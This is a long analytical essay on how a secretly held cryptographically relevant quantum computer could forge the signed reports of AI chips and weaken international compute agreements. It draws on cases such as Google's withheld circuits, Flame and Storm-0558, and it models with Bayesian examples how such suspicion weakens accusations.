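Around mid-2025, Gidney found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves by a factor of ten. He intended to publish it, as he had published earlier improvements, but this time others objected. They argued that if a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) might be only a few years away, some hardware makers would not be able to replace their cryptography in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, Google published an estimate of the resources the attack would need, withheld the circuit designs, and provided a zero-knowledge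 proof that it had them.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example. A program takes two secret numbers, adds them and outputs 5. The proof shows that the program ran and output 5, but someone checking it cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

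Google's secret input was a circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve, the step that makes up nearly all of the attack. The circuit uses ordinary reversible logic, so a normal computer can simulate it on one input at a time. Google published the circuit's hash, which committed the company to that circuit, and generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's data so that it could not choose easy ones. A program ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. The proof shows that this program finished without error and that the counts stayed under the published limits.

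Within three weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Its engineer Keegan Ryan found that Google's program did not check the labels on the operations it read in. If he gave an invalid label to a Toffoli gate, the kind that takes the most resources to run, the program carried it out but did not count it. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, so he could reset a qubit to zero at any time, which breaks the rule that the circuit must be reversible. His circuit gave the right answers and used nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, but Google's own checking software accepted a proof that it used none and needed only 1,164 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's best.

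Google has since repaired the program, and its estimates still stand. But a reader who could not judge the physics had to rely on the program, and for those weeks it would have accepted a circuit that no quantum computer could run.

The circuits stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match them. Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates, and he put his code online.

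The hard part of adding two points is a kind of division, which circuits perform with a version of Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors. The algorithm normally updates two pairs of numbers together, so all four take up memory. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the algorithm on one pair and records only which steps it took, as a string of bits. It then replays those steps on the other pair to build the answer. He took the idea from an earlier paper on a different problem. Gidney admits that Google had itself revealed the technique four months before the proof, in a paper on another quantum algorithm.

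By September an open contest had beaten them both. *ECDSA.Fail* describes a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, compared with 2.7 million gates in Google's version with the fewest qubits.

### What the two months showed

Gidney concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". Announcing that a solution exists while keeping it secret draws people to the problem, and knowing that it can be solved can be enough for them to solve it. A hostile government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

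In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026), Marin Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, expects lawyers and security officials to draw a different lesson. He agrees that open publication is better for defenders, but points out that Google's secrecy failed because rivals had exact figures to aim for and a trail of earlier papers to follow. A laboratory that announces nothing gives rivals neither. In his view, the episode shows only that partial disclosure fails.

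The dates support Ivezic. Gidney had his method for about ten months before Google announced it, and the crucial technique was in print for the last four of them. Nobody published a matching circuit during that time, but someone did two months after the announcement. This is only one case, and somebody else may have found the method and kept quiet. Even so, complete secrecy lasted about five times as long as partial secrecy, and it ended only because Google chose to announce the result.

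A withheld circuit would help State A hide its hardware too. Outsiders judge whether a quantum computer is dangerous by comparing it with the best published attack. If State A had a circuit that needed a third as many qubits as that attack, a publicly known machine that outsiders thought harmless could already be breaking keys.

Ivezic has heard rumours that at least a couple of companies are withholding results, but says he cannot verify the rumours. He can document that Google consulted the American government before publishing. The government was also closely involved in handling the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Ivezic adds that much of the remaining work, such as faster error correction and better control software, happens on machines that laboratories already own. Such progress requires no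 new building or large equipment order.

### Two secrets that lasted

A state has kept advances in cryptography completely secret before. At Britain's GCHQ, James Ellis conceived of public-key cryptography around 1970. Clifford Cocks devised what is now called RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon worked out a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ivezic notes that GCHQ kept all of this classified until December 1997, a month after Ellis's death.

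GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years but was ahead of public research for only about four of them. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing about GCHQ's work, so for the remaining 20 years the secrecy hid only the fact that GCHQ had been first.

IBM and the NSA kept a real lead in codebreaking for longer. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing DES, which became the American standard cipher. In this method, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads through the cipher, which can reveal the key. IBM strengthened DES against the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method in the late 1980s, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery and the secrecy in 1994. Ivezic counts 16 years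 in which IBM withheld this fundamental technique.

Both secrets were ideas that only a few people needed to know. They are good precedents for hiding a circuit, but they offer little evidence about hiding a machine, because nobody had to order refrigerators or hire laser engineers. The GCHQ case is also a warning to State A, because open researchers in an active field can make the same discovery within a few years even if nobody leaks it, and quantum computing has far more researchers and money than cryptography had in 1973.

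The closest precedent among machines is the bombe, which the Allies hid from Germany. But this was in wartime, and no company was trying to build one for sale.

### What is known of the American and Chinese programmes

The best public view of a state's attempt comes from documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA and the *Washington Post* published in January 2014. *NSA keys into quantum computing* (Cartwright, 2014) reports that the agency wanted "a cryptologically useful quantum computer". The NSA had openly founded a quantum research institute with the University of Maryland and NIST in 2006, and the documents revealed a classified effort at Maryland alongside it. The classified work was part of a programme called Penetrating Hard Targets, which had a budget of $79.7 million.

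The NSA was not close to building a quantum codebreaker. It hoped to have full control of two semiconductor qubits by the end of September 2013, but a laboratory in Innsbruck had already entangled 14 atomic qubits in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair, because the NSA's qubits were probably silicon, and nobody had openly shown more than one silicon qubit. Cartwright thought the agency might therefore be slightly ahead in silicon. Jonathan Home, a physicist at ETH Zurich, guessed that a manager had picked silicon because factories can make large arrays of it, without thinking hard enough about error correction.

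This fits Parker's view that a secret programme would struggle to outpace the open laboratories. But it shows only one agency's position in 2013, and two qubits were far short of a capability worth hiding. The classified effort also stayed out of the press until a contractor leaked the files. Few physicists were surprised to read about it, and Raymond Laflamme, a quantum theorist at the University of Waterloo, rated his surprise at zero out of ten.

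The American government now does a good deal of its quantum work in public. President Trump signed orders on quantum research and on post-quantum cryptography on 22 June 2026, and eight days later the NSA's physics laboratory and the Army Research Office started an initiative that includes domestic supplies of specialised parts, as War on the Rocks reports. None of this shows what classified work has achieved since 2013.

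Less is documented about China. Ivezic cites a US congressional commission, which said in November 2025 that it assumes China is aggressively pursuing a CRQC and obscuring where its most advanced programmes are. This is an assumption, and the commission advises one of China's rivals. Ivezic also cites MERICS, a German research institute on China, which found that Chinese institutions hold the passports of their strategic scientists. Some analysts think Chinese publications trail the real work by 18 to 24 months, but Ivezic tried to check this figure and could not.

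China's best-documented quantum project is a communications network with more than 12,000 kilometres of fibre, according to War on the Rocks. The network distributes encryption keys and cannot break encryption. It is evidence that the Chinese state will pay for quantum technology on a large scale, but it has little bearing on whether China has a codebreaking machine.

### Months, years and other people's machines

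Parker says the worst case, in which a hostile state uses a CRQC "for many years against totally unsuspecting victims", is highly unlikely. State A does need years for slow work such as deriving the individual keys of 100,000 chips.

A lead of a few months would be enough to break the root key, which takes only one run, and leads of that length are common. Ivezic estimates that quantum laboratories usually publish a result 6 to 18 months after obtaining it, even when they aren't trying to hide it.

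The lead that State A needs also shrinks as industry advances. In early 2026, State A would have had to be about a thousand times ahead of the public superconducting machines. Once a company has shown half the necessary qubits working together, State A needs to be ahead only by a factor of two. A secret CRQC is therefore most plausible in the last year or two before an open one. The secrecy would be brief, but most AI chips in use during that time would probably still have elliptic-curve identities.

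State A might also be able to break codes without owning a quantum computer. If a company on its territory builds a large one for chemistry, the government can ask for or demand time on it. The company will already have hired the staff, bought the parts and explained its electricity use. None of Parker's four obstacles would remain, because each concerns hiding a machine, and State A would have to hide only what it ran on one.

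Governments have strong powers to restrict who can use a technology. Since September 2024, American export rules have required a licence to share certain quantum technology with nationals of some countries, even inside an American laboratory. According to War on the Rocks, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within days of their launch. Ivezic expects the same powers to extend to quantum results. However, the Anthropic order became news at once, a reminder that it is easier to force a company to act than to keep everyone in it quiet.

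The number of people who would have to keep the secret depends on the type of machine. A superconducting machine might break a 384-bit root key in 71 minutes, which a few trusted operators could log as maintenance. An atomic machine would need days or weeks, and paying customers would ask why it was unavailable. In either case, the engineers could probably tell what they were running, because the attack would need most of the machine and would repeat the same point addition dozens of times, which is a recognisable pattern.

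If the company had announced a machine of that size, State B would at least know that someone could break its keys. Parker expects most vulnerable organisations to start replacing their cryptography as soon as that happens, and they could probably replace it for web traffic within a year or two. State B could not replace the cryptography in a GPU that has an elliptic-curve identity fused into it, so it would have to replace the chip or keep accepting reports that State A's government could have forged in an evening on a computer advertised for designing catalysts.

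## How other states might find out

State B cannot detect a forgery by checking the signature, because a signature made with a derived key passes the same check as a genuine one. Elliptic-curve signatures vary because the signer picks a new random number for each one, but a forger can do the same.

State B would instead have to notice something odd in the circumstances, as the US State Department did when it caught a set of forged signatures in 2023.

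### The forged tokens of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China got into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, targeted the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing, among others, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

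The group used access tokens, small signed files that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Only Microsoft's login system should issue them, but the group signed its own with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open government and business accounts as well.

The mail servers accepted every signature, but the State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for a log of each time a program opened someone's messages. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the log with normal activity, and in mid-June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft. Few if any of the other victims had the log.

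Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices, and British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft realised that its login system had never issued the tokens and that the key used to sign them should have been retired in March 2021. Because the key was out of service, any new signature made with it had to be the group's, which made the intrusion much easier to trace.

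Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key. One was that the group had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography, and another was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. The Cyber Safety Review Board consistently gives the number as 46, so the 49 in The Stack's *Microsoft’s “top notch” China hack post-mortem was "troubling" speculation* is probably a mistake.

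The Board established how the group used the key, but not how or when the group got it. In September 2023 Microsoft had said the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. The group could have reached such a file through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key, and it took six months to correct its statement. It also found no sign of an insider, and it no longer had the logs that might have shown how the group got the key.

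The facts the Board reports count against the quantum hypothesis, which it does not consider. Microsoft published the public keys for consumer and business accounts at the same address. A group that could derive private keys from them could have derived a current business key, and would not have needed an old consumer key and a software flaw. When Microsoft revoked the old key, the group tried to make new tokens, failed, and went back to phishing. This fits theft, since a thief can use only the keys it has stolen. A very careful group with a quantum computer might imitate a thief, but that argument could explain away any evidence of theft.

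State B could run this test deliberately by replacing a suspect key with a new one of the same type, made and stored somewhere better guarded, and waiting. If valid forgeries started again, either a thief had got into the new place too, or nobody was stealing keys.

### The trace in Flame's certificate

Flame, a spying program discovered in May 2012, infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. Stevens explains in *Counter-cryptanalysis* how its makers got the signature without knowing Microsoft's private key.

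A digital signature covers a file's hash, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same hash. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same hash. One looked harmless, and a Microsoft licensing service signed it automatically. Flame's makers then copied the signature to the other certificate, which let them sign software as Microsoft. This worked because the service still used MD5, a hash function that researchers had broken in 2004.

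An attacker can make two different files produce the same MD5 hash by adding specially calculated blocks to both, so that the differences between them cancel out. Only a few patterns of difference are known to work. Stevens had written a program that applies each of 222 such combinations to a single file and checks whether the altered version would have the same hash. An ordinary file has practically no chance of producing a match. Stevens had only the malicious certificate, not the harmless one it was paired with, but in 0.03 seconds the program found four of these blocks and reconstructed how the differences had cancelled.

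The reconstruction did not match any published method. Stevens had expected to find his own attack, which was public by then, but someone had developed a different one in secret. His institute, CWI in Amsterdam, said in 2012 that the design had taken "world-class cryptanalysis", although Stevens later found that parts of it were less efficient than his own free software. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens deduced much more about the method from the same certificate.

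Flame's makers had therefore revealed a secret technique by using it. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, took this as evidence that a large state was responsible, but said he would have expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to run that risk. Discovery was still fairly slow, since the certificate became valid in February 2010, more than two years before anyone found Flame. The spying program drew attention, rather than the signature.

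Stevens's approach works when an attacker has to feed specially made data into the cryptography, as Flame's makers did. State A would leave no such trace, because it can derive a key without that kind of data and then sign normally.

### Records that disagree with a signed report

The simplest sign of forgery is a signed report that does not match other records. Google, for instance, gives many of its login credentials a unique number and records them in a database, so it can reject a credential it never issued even if the signature is valid. Microsoft (2026) is introducing auditable signing for its most important keys. If State B's data centres logged every report their chips signed, officials could quickly tell if an incriminating report was missing from the log.

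But State B keeps that log, so State C may suspect that someone deleted the entry. The log also cannot expose forged reports from State A's chips, because State A keeps the records for those. And a missing entry shows that a report is false, but not how the forger got the key.

State B could also use a hidden mark to detect forged signatures. Some cloud companies put private data into their tokens so that they can recognise tokens made elsewhere, though the Cyber Safety Review Board warns that an attacker might notice the data and copy it. State B's chips could use a mark that is harder to copy. Each chip would calculate the "random" number in its signature by hashing the message together with an extra secret. Someone who held the secret could repeat the calculation and check whether the signature matched. State A's CRQC would reveal the signing key but not the extra secret, because it does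 not break hash functions.

The drawback is that anyone who knows the random number used to make an elliptic-curve signature can calculate the private key from it. State B would have to guard these numbers as carefully as the keys, and if it let State C repeat the check, State C could also forge signatures.

### Vault keys and decoys

A manufacturer may keep its root key on a computer that has never been connected to a network, in a guarded room, and use it only a few times a year. The staff would know how many certificates they had signed with it. If they had signed six and a seventh turned up, theft of the key by an outsider would be an unlikely explanation.

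As with an invented licence, though, somebody has to compare the certificates in use with the vault's list, and a valid signature gives a verifier no reason to check. Even if the comparison revealed a mismatch, an insider might have copied the key when it was made, or a thief might have found a backup.

A decoy key can rule out theft and leaks. State B can make a public key on an elliptic curve without ever generating the private key. It hashes an ordinary sentence, treats the result as one coordinate of a point, and tries another sentence if no such point exists on the curve. A matching private key exists, but nobody has ever seen it, so nobody could have stolen or leaked it. If a valid signature from that key appeared, someone must have computed the private key.

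The manufacturer could certify such keys as if they belonged to real chips, and State B could list them as spares in storage. The keys could not pass as working chips because they could never answer a challenge, so State A might avoid them.

State A might also happen never to pick a decoy. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 keys on State B's list are decoys. If State A derives five randomly chosen keys to frame State B, the chance that at least one is a decoy is about 0.5 per cent. If it derives 1,000, the chance is about 63 per cent, but State B still learns nothing until State A signs something with a decoy. Decoys are therefore more likely to expose mass forgery than a framing that uses only a few keys.

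Similar public tripwires exist. Babbush and colleagues mention that in 2013 people used Bitcoin to offer bounties to anyone who could show a weakness in certain hash functions. A bounty on a decoy key might tempt a hobbyist or a company, but it is unlikely to tempt an intelligence service trying to hide its quantum computer.

None of these signs would appear if State A only read messages, so State B would need a decoy to detect it. State B could send a false inspection plan over only one vulnerable link, then watch whether lorries left the site named in the plan. If they did, State A had probably read the plan, but it might have done so by bribing a clerk or breaking into a computer at either end rather than by breaking the encryption. Repeating the test between two freshly installed machines, with only two trusted officials involved, would make those other explanations less likely.

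### Old bitcoins

Early Bitcoin transactions put the recipient's public key directly into the public record. Babbush and colleagues at Google count about 1.7 million bitcoins held this way, nearly 9 per cent of the total. Many of the owners have probably lost their private keys, so the coins have not moved for years. Anyone with a CRQC could derive the private keys and take the coins. The group thinks it conceivable that the world will first detect a CRQC through the blockchain, before anyone announces one.

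Bitcoin keys are also shorter than the 384-bit keys in NVIDIA's published tables, so a thief's quantum computer might be able to break them a little earlier. State B could then get some warning from such a theft before its chips were at risk.

If a single old address suddenly empties, that shows very little, because the owner may have found an old hard disk. Dozens of unrelated ones emptying within a month would be much harder to explain. But State A could leave the coins alone. If its machine was giving it State B's diplomatic traffic, it would be foolish to risk losing that access for money it could raise by selling bonds. State B therefore cannot conclude from untouched coins that no machine exists. Thefts would be more likely to expose a criminal group, or an engineer who used the machine without permission.

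### A rival changes its own cryptography

A state that can break elliptic curves will not want to depend on them. In 2015, the NSA turned away from elliptic curves years before any post-quantum standard existed, and *The Coming CRQC Blackout* treats that as a sign of what the agency privately believed. Its author, Marin Ivezic, also notes that Google announced a 2029 deadline for replacing its own vulnerable cryptography before it published the estimates that explained the urgency.

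The NSA's beliefs about the future did not show what it already owned. According to the Snowden documents, the agency was still working towards two qubits in 2013, so a foreign analyst who concluded in 2015 that it already had a cryptographically relevant quantum computer would almost certainly have been wrong.

Replacing old cryptography quickly is an even weaker sign of secret codebreaking now that so many organisations are replacing theirs at the same time. Microsoft has brought forward its own changeover, and says the hardest part for most organisations is finding out where they use the old cryptography. A ministry in State A that replaced everything this year might simply be well managed. It would be more suspicious if State A did the work in an unusual order, for instance by urgently replacing the signing keys in minor equipment that other governments were leaving until 2035. State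 A could avoid attention by protecting its secret networks first and leaving its public websites on the normal timetable.

### Theft, insiders, faulty random numbers and new mathematics

Faulty random numbers are the least familiar of the rival explanations. An RSA key is safe only if nobody else has used either of its prime factors. Suppose a badly made chip has the public number 3233 and another from the same factory has 4331. Real keys use numbers too large to factor easily, but Euclid's algorithm can still quickly find a factor that two of them share, which here is 61. Dividing by 61 gives the other factors, 53 and 71, and both private keys can then be calculated. An elliptic-curve private key can also be calculated if the signer uses the same random number twice. In 2010 hackers calculated the key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had used the same number every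 time.

An attack that exploits faulty random numbers would look much like an attack with a CRQC to an investigator, because the attacker uses only public data and never accesses the vault. But State B can check for the fault afterwards by searching its old keys for shared factors and its old signatures for repeated random numbers. Faults that make the numbers only slightly predictable are harder to find.

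| Sign | Outside theft | Insider | Faulty random numbers | New classical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report missing from the chip's log | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Extra signature from a vault key | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Signature from a decoy that never had a known private key | No | No | No | Possible |
| Many old bitcoin addresses emptied at once | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible if they used the same software | Possible |

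A new classical attack, a mathematical method that runs on ordinary computers, remains possible in every row. Flame showed that states do develop attacks in secret, but it built on a known weakness, and nobody has published a comparable weakness in elliptic curves at these key sizes. For most practical purposes, State B would not need to know whether it faced a classical attack or a quantum computer, because it would have to stop trusting the signatures either way. The difference would matter when it chose replacements, since a mathematical breakthrough might also affect schemes that a quantum computer cannot break.

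Theft and misuse by insiders are harder to dismiss because they are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B sees a 1 in 100 chance that someone has stolen the key in a particular vault, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that State A has a CRQC and has used it on that key. After one forged signature, theft is still ten times as likely as a CRQC. If a second forged signature then appears from an unrelated vault in another country, the CRQC becomes ten times as likely as theft, because two independent thefts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance, while a single CRQC could account for both signatures. However, the thefts may not be independent, since one spy may have had access to both vaults. Both vaults may also have used the same faulty signing device.

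To reason like this, State B would need to collect the cases in one place. If a bank, a chip maker and a ministry each found one odd signature and quietly blamed a thief, nobody would see the pattern. Germany's inquiries into Enigma failed in a similar way because each stopped once it found an ordinary explanation.

### Proving it without explaining it

State A might also decide to tell others, either to deter State B or to bargain before State B's new cryptography makes its quantum computer less useful. Ivezic points out that State A could prove the capability without revealing the method, by factoring a public RSA challenge number or producing a valid signature from a key it was never given.

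Many years ago, RSA Laboratories, a company that promoted the scheme, published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge, and nobody has publicly factored the 617-digit one. If State A published its two factors, anyone could check them by multiplying them on a laptop. A stubborn sceptic could still suspect that the factors had leaked, because whoever made the number must once have known them.

A fresh elliptic-curve challenge avoids this. State C could hash that morning's newspaper headline to get a point on the curve, then ask State A for the private key for that point. Nobody could have known the key in advance. State C could check the reply in a fraction of a second, and the time State A took to answer would put an upper limit on how long its machine needs per key.

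This is much stronger evidence than Google's zero-knowledge proof, which was about the resources a circuit needs and did not show that anyone had a machine to run it on. It would still not show whether State A had used a quantum computer or a new classical method, when State A first had the capability, or which old reports it had forged.

State B should expect false claims too. Ivezic says companies have claimed to have broken 4,096-bit RSA keys, but no such claim has survived scrutiny, and the numbers quantum computers have publicly factored are more like 15 and 21. As real research becomes more secret, a fraud can say that the proof is classified. Ivezic proposes asking for a demonstration on a public example, which would not reveal the method.

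Small demonstrations are a poor early warning. Some researchers have proposed a series of elliptic-curve challenges, from 6-bit keys up to 256-bit ones, so that the public can track how close the danger is. Babbush and colleagues doubt this would work, because a quantum computer design that has overcome its main engineering problems might go from breaking 32-bit keys to breaking 256-bit ones very quickly. They would treat a public break of a 32-bit key as a possible sign that defenders had already waited too long.

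A demonstration could also come from an individual rather than State A's government. An engineer who wanted the world to know could anonymously post the factors of the 617-digit number, which are short enough to copy out by hand. Anyone could verify them within minutes, and every government would then know that somebody could break RSA, without knowing who it was.

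## What suspicion does to an agreement

If an engineer did post those factors anonymously, every government would wonder which of the others owned the machine. Governments may also become suspicious without such a post. State C's trust in a signed report depends on what it believes about other states' laboratories, so a mistaken suspicion can damage the agreement as much as a correct one.

### How a small doubt weakens an accusation

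Suppose State A accuses State B of breaking the training limit and gives State C a signed report from one of State B's chips. The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing the report, State C thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state breaks the limit in any given year. Signed evidence of a breach appears in 90 per cent of cases where a state breaks the limit, and in 0.1 per cent of cases where it does not, because of faulty firmware or a clerk's mistake.

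Out of 100,000 such cases, 5,000 would be violations, and 4,500 of those would produce signed evidence. The other 95,000 would produce 95 false alarms. Of the 4,595 accusations, 4,500 would be true, or about 98 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. With V for a violation and E for the signed evidence:

P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / [P(E | V) × P(V) + P(E | not V) × P(not V)]

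= 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.98

Now suppose State C thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that State A has a CRQC and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance that it would forge evidence against State B, for a combined 2 per cent chance of a forged accusation. The 95,000 innocent cases would then produce about 1,900 forgeries as well as the 95 false alarms. Only 4,500 of roughly 6,500 accusations, or about 69 per cent, would be true.

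On this calculation, State C will see a 31 per cent chance that the accusation is false even if State A has no quantum computer and is passing on a real report from a real chip. If State C wants to be 90 per cent sure before it imposes sanctions, believing there is slightly more than a 2 per cent chance that State A has a CRQC is enough to stop it. State B may then decide that cheating has become safer.

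Other evidence can restore most of the lost confidence. Suppose State C obtains power readings that are 20 times as likely if State B cheated as if it did not. The odds of guilt, which were about 2.26 to 1, rise to about 45 to 1, or 98 per cent again. If the readings were only five times as likely under guilt, the probability would be 92 per cent. In both cases the readings must be independent of State A. They add very little if State A supplied them or could have forged the meter's signature.

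### Why clean reports lose less

State B also reads the reports that State A's chips send, and nearly all of them show nothing wrong. If the signatures were trustworthy, 500 of the 5,000 violations would go unnoticed, and 94,905 innocent cases would give clean reports. The chance that a clean report missed a violation would therefore be about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that State A can forge its own chips' reports, and that it would always do so if it cheated. Forgery would then hide another 450 violations, and State B's confidence in a clean report would fall from 99.5 per cent to about 99 per cent. This is much smaller than the drop of almost 30 points in State C's confidence in an accusation.

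Forgery weakens accusations more than clean reports, because an accusation is convincing only if innocent states almost never face one. Even a 2 per cent chance of forgery makes false accusations 21 times as common. Forgery raises the share of violations that the checks miss from 10 to 19 per cent, which is less than double. State B also loses less when it cannot trust a clean report, because even a worthless one only returns it to the 5 per cent risk it started with.

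The smaller change, the rise in hidden violations, may still be the more dangerous. In an agreement among 20 states, all under the same suspicion, it would add about one hidden violation a decade. If that violation gave one state a lasting lead in AI, it could do more harm than many unresolved disputes.

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 10 per cent chance of a CRQC and the 20 per cent chance of forging an accusation.

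| Assumption | Chance that an accusation is true | Chance that a clean report hides a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion of a CRQC | 98% | 0.5% |
| Starting assumptions | 69% | 1.0% |
| 1% chance of a CRQC | 94% | 0.6% |
| 50% chance of a CRQC | 32% | 2.8% |
| Holder would forge an accusation 2% of the time | 94% | 1.0% |
| Holder would forge an accusation 50% of the time | 48% | 1.0% |
| 1% chance of a violation | 30% | 0.2% |
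| 20% chance of a violation | 91% | 4.5% |

The chance that a holder would forge an accusation is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A state that values the intelligence it gets from codebreaking has good reason to forge very rarely, and if the chance is only 2 per cent, the damage is slight. But State C cannot observe this restraint. The chance also varies, and State A would be most tempted to forge in a crisis, when State C would have the least time to check.

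### Denials and false accusations

Even if State B did cheat and the report is real, State B can deny that its chip signed the report and claim that State A computed the key. Without the possibility of a CRQC, State B would have to claim that someone had stolen the key or tampered with the chip, and investigators could look for signs of that. Computing the key leaves no such signs, so finding none does not count against State B's claim. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the same problem with faked videos, which help guilty people dismiss real ones, and called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

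State C can learn almost nothing from the denial, because an innocent state would deny it too. It can learn more from what State B does next. If State B really believes that someone can compute its keys, it should urgently stop using keys of that type, including the ones that protect its own firmware updates. If it carries on as before, State C can reasonably doubt the story.

State B could also invite inspectors. Suppose an innocent state would do so 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent. An invitation would lower the chance of guilt from 69 per cent to 36, and a refusal would raise it to 90. In practice the two invitation rates would probably be closer, since a guilty state might clear out the building first and an innocent one might refuse because it does military work there.

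If State B dismisses signatures that count against it, it cannot easily rely on signatures to accuse State A. A government that expects to accuse more often than it is accused would therefore be reluctant to start repudiating them. But if both governments repudiate whatever embarrasses them, the chips' reports can no longer settle a dispute.

Even without a forged report, State B could falsely accuse State A of secretly having a CRQC, and State A would struggle to disprove it. If State A opened one laboratory, State B could say that the machine was in another. Iraq had a similar difficulty before the 2003 invasion. UN inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the American and British governments treated gaps in Iraq's records as signs of concealment. Searchers found none after the invasion either.

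### Conceal, reveal or bluff

If State A has a CRQC and conceals it, it can keep reading State B's messages, but its secrecy also exposes other states to suspicion. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their goods are sound, buyers will assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof. That reasoning fails here because a state without a CRQC cannot prove that it lacks one. State C cannot distinguish that state's silence from State A's, so it may suspect every country with a large physics programme.

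State A could instead reveal the machine by solving a fresh challenge. This might frighten State B into concessions, since it would have to assume that State A could read its recorded traffic. But State B would hurry to replace its encryption, and State A's evidence would lose most of its value. If the chance of a CRQC rose from 10 per cent to certainty and the other numbers stayed the same, an accusation from State A would be only about 19 per cent credible. State A's clean reports would be worth nothing as evidence, even if it had never forged one. Revealing the machine therefore makes most sense when State B has nearly finished replacing its encryption, or when State A no longer cares about the agreement.

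A state without a CRQC might bluff about having one. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American satellites helped show in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, but by then fear of a "missile gap" had helped speed up America's own missile building. A bluff about a CRQC could backfire similarly by pushing State B to replace its vulnerable cryptography before State A could break it.

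If a state openly bluffs that it has a codebreaking quantum computer, State C can expose the bluff by setting a challenge, so hinting is safer. A state that wants to explain away evidence that it cheated would do better to spread a rumour that its accuser has such a machine, since boasting about its own does not help.

### Do governments decide on signatures?

A sceptic could say that secret codebreaking matters little here because governments judge treaty compliance by intelligence and politics, and can do so without cryptographically signed data from chips. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It kept much of its evidence secret, and Russia denied the charge. In December 2018 the other NATO countries publicly agreed that Russia was in breach, and the United States left the treaty the following August.

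The sceptic is largely right about serious disputes between states with satellites and spies. But a computation is harder to watch than a test range, and satellites cannot tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one in the same building. Many governments also have no intelligence service that could find out. An export licensing office may have to check thousands of chips in dozens of countries, so it needs routine evidence that it can process without involving spies each time.

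Politics also affects the calculation through each government's initial beliefs. Suppose an ally of State A initially puts the chance that State B is cheating at 20 per cent, while a friend of State B puts it at 1 per cent. If signatures are trustworthy, a signed report raises the ally's estimate to more than 99 per cent and the friend's to 90, so they can act together. With the starting suspicion of a CRQC, the ally's estimate reaches 91 per cent and the friend's only 30. They would probably also disagree about how likely State A is to forge, which would widen the gap. An agreement between rivals needs evidence that can persuade both of them, and this use of signatures is the most vulnerable to suspicion.

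### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

A real case of suspected secret codebreaking began in November 2026, although it concerned discoveries made with AI rather than quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent the year publishing claimed proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, which made it easier to believe that one of them had also broken RSA.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how the rumour spread. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours that one or both companies had a fast way to factor large numbers. He said he did not know how much to believe them, and the comment is now struck through. But he was "virtually certain" that the companies were holding back something important about cryptography,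 and *Nature* and *The Guardian* quoted this opinion. Four days later an app developer posted that he had heard a laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people, while the companies said nothing.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical result about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The result did not concern RSA, and for two days the rumour seemed to be over.

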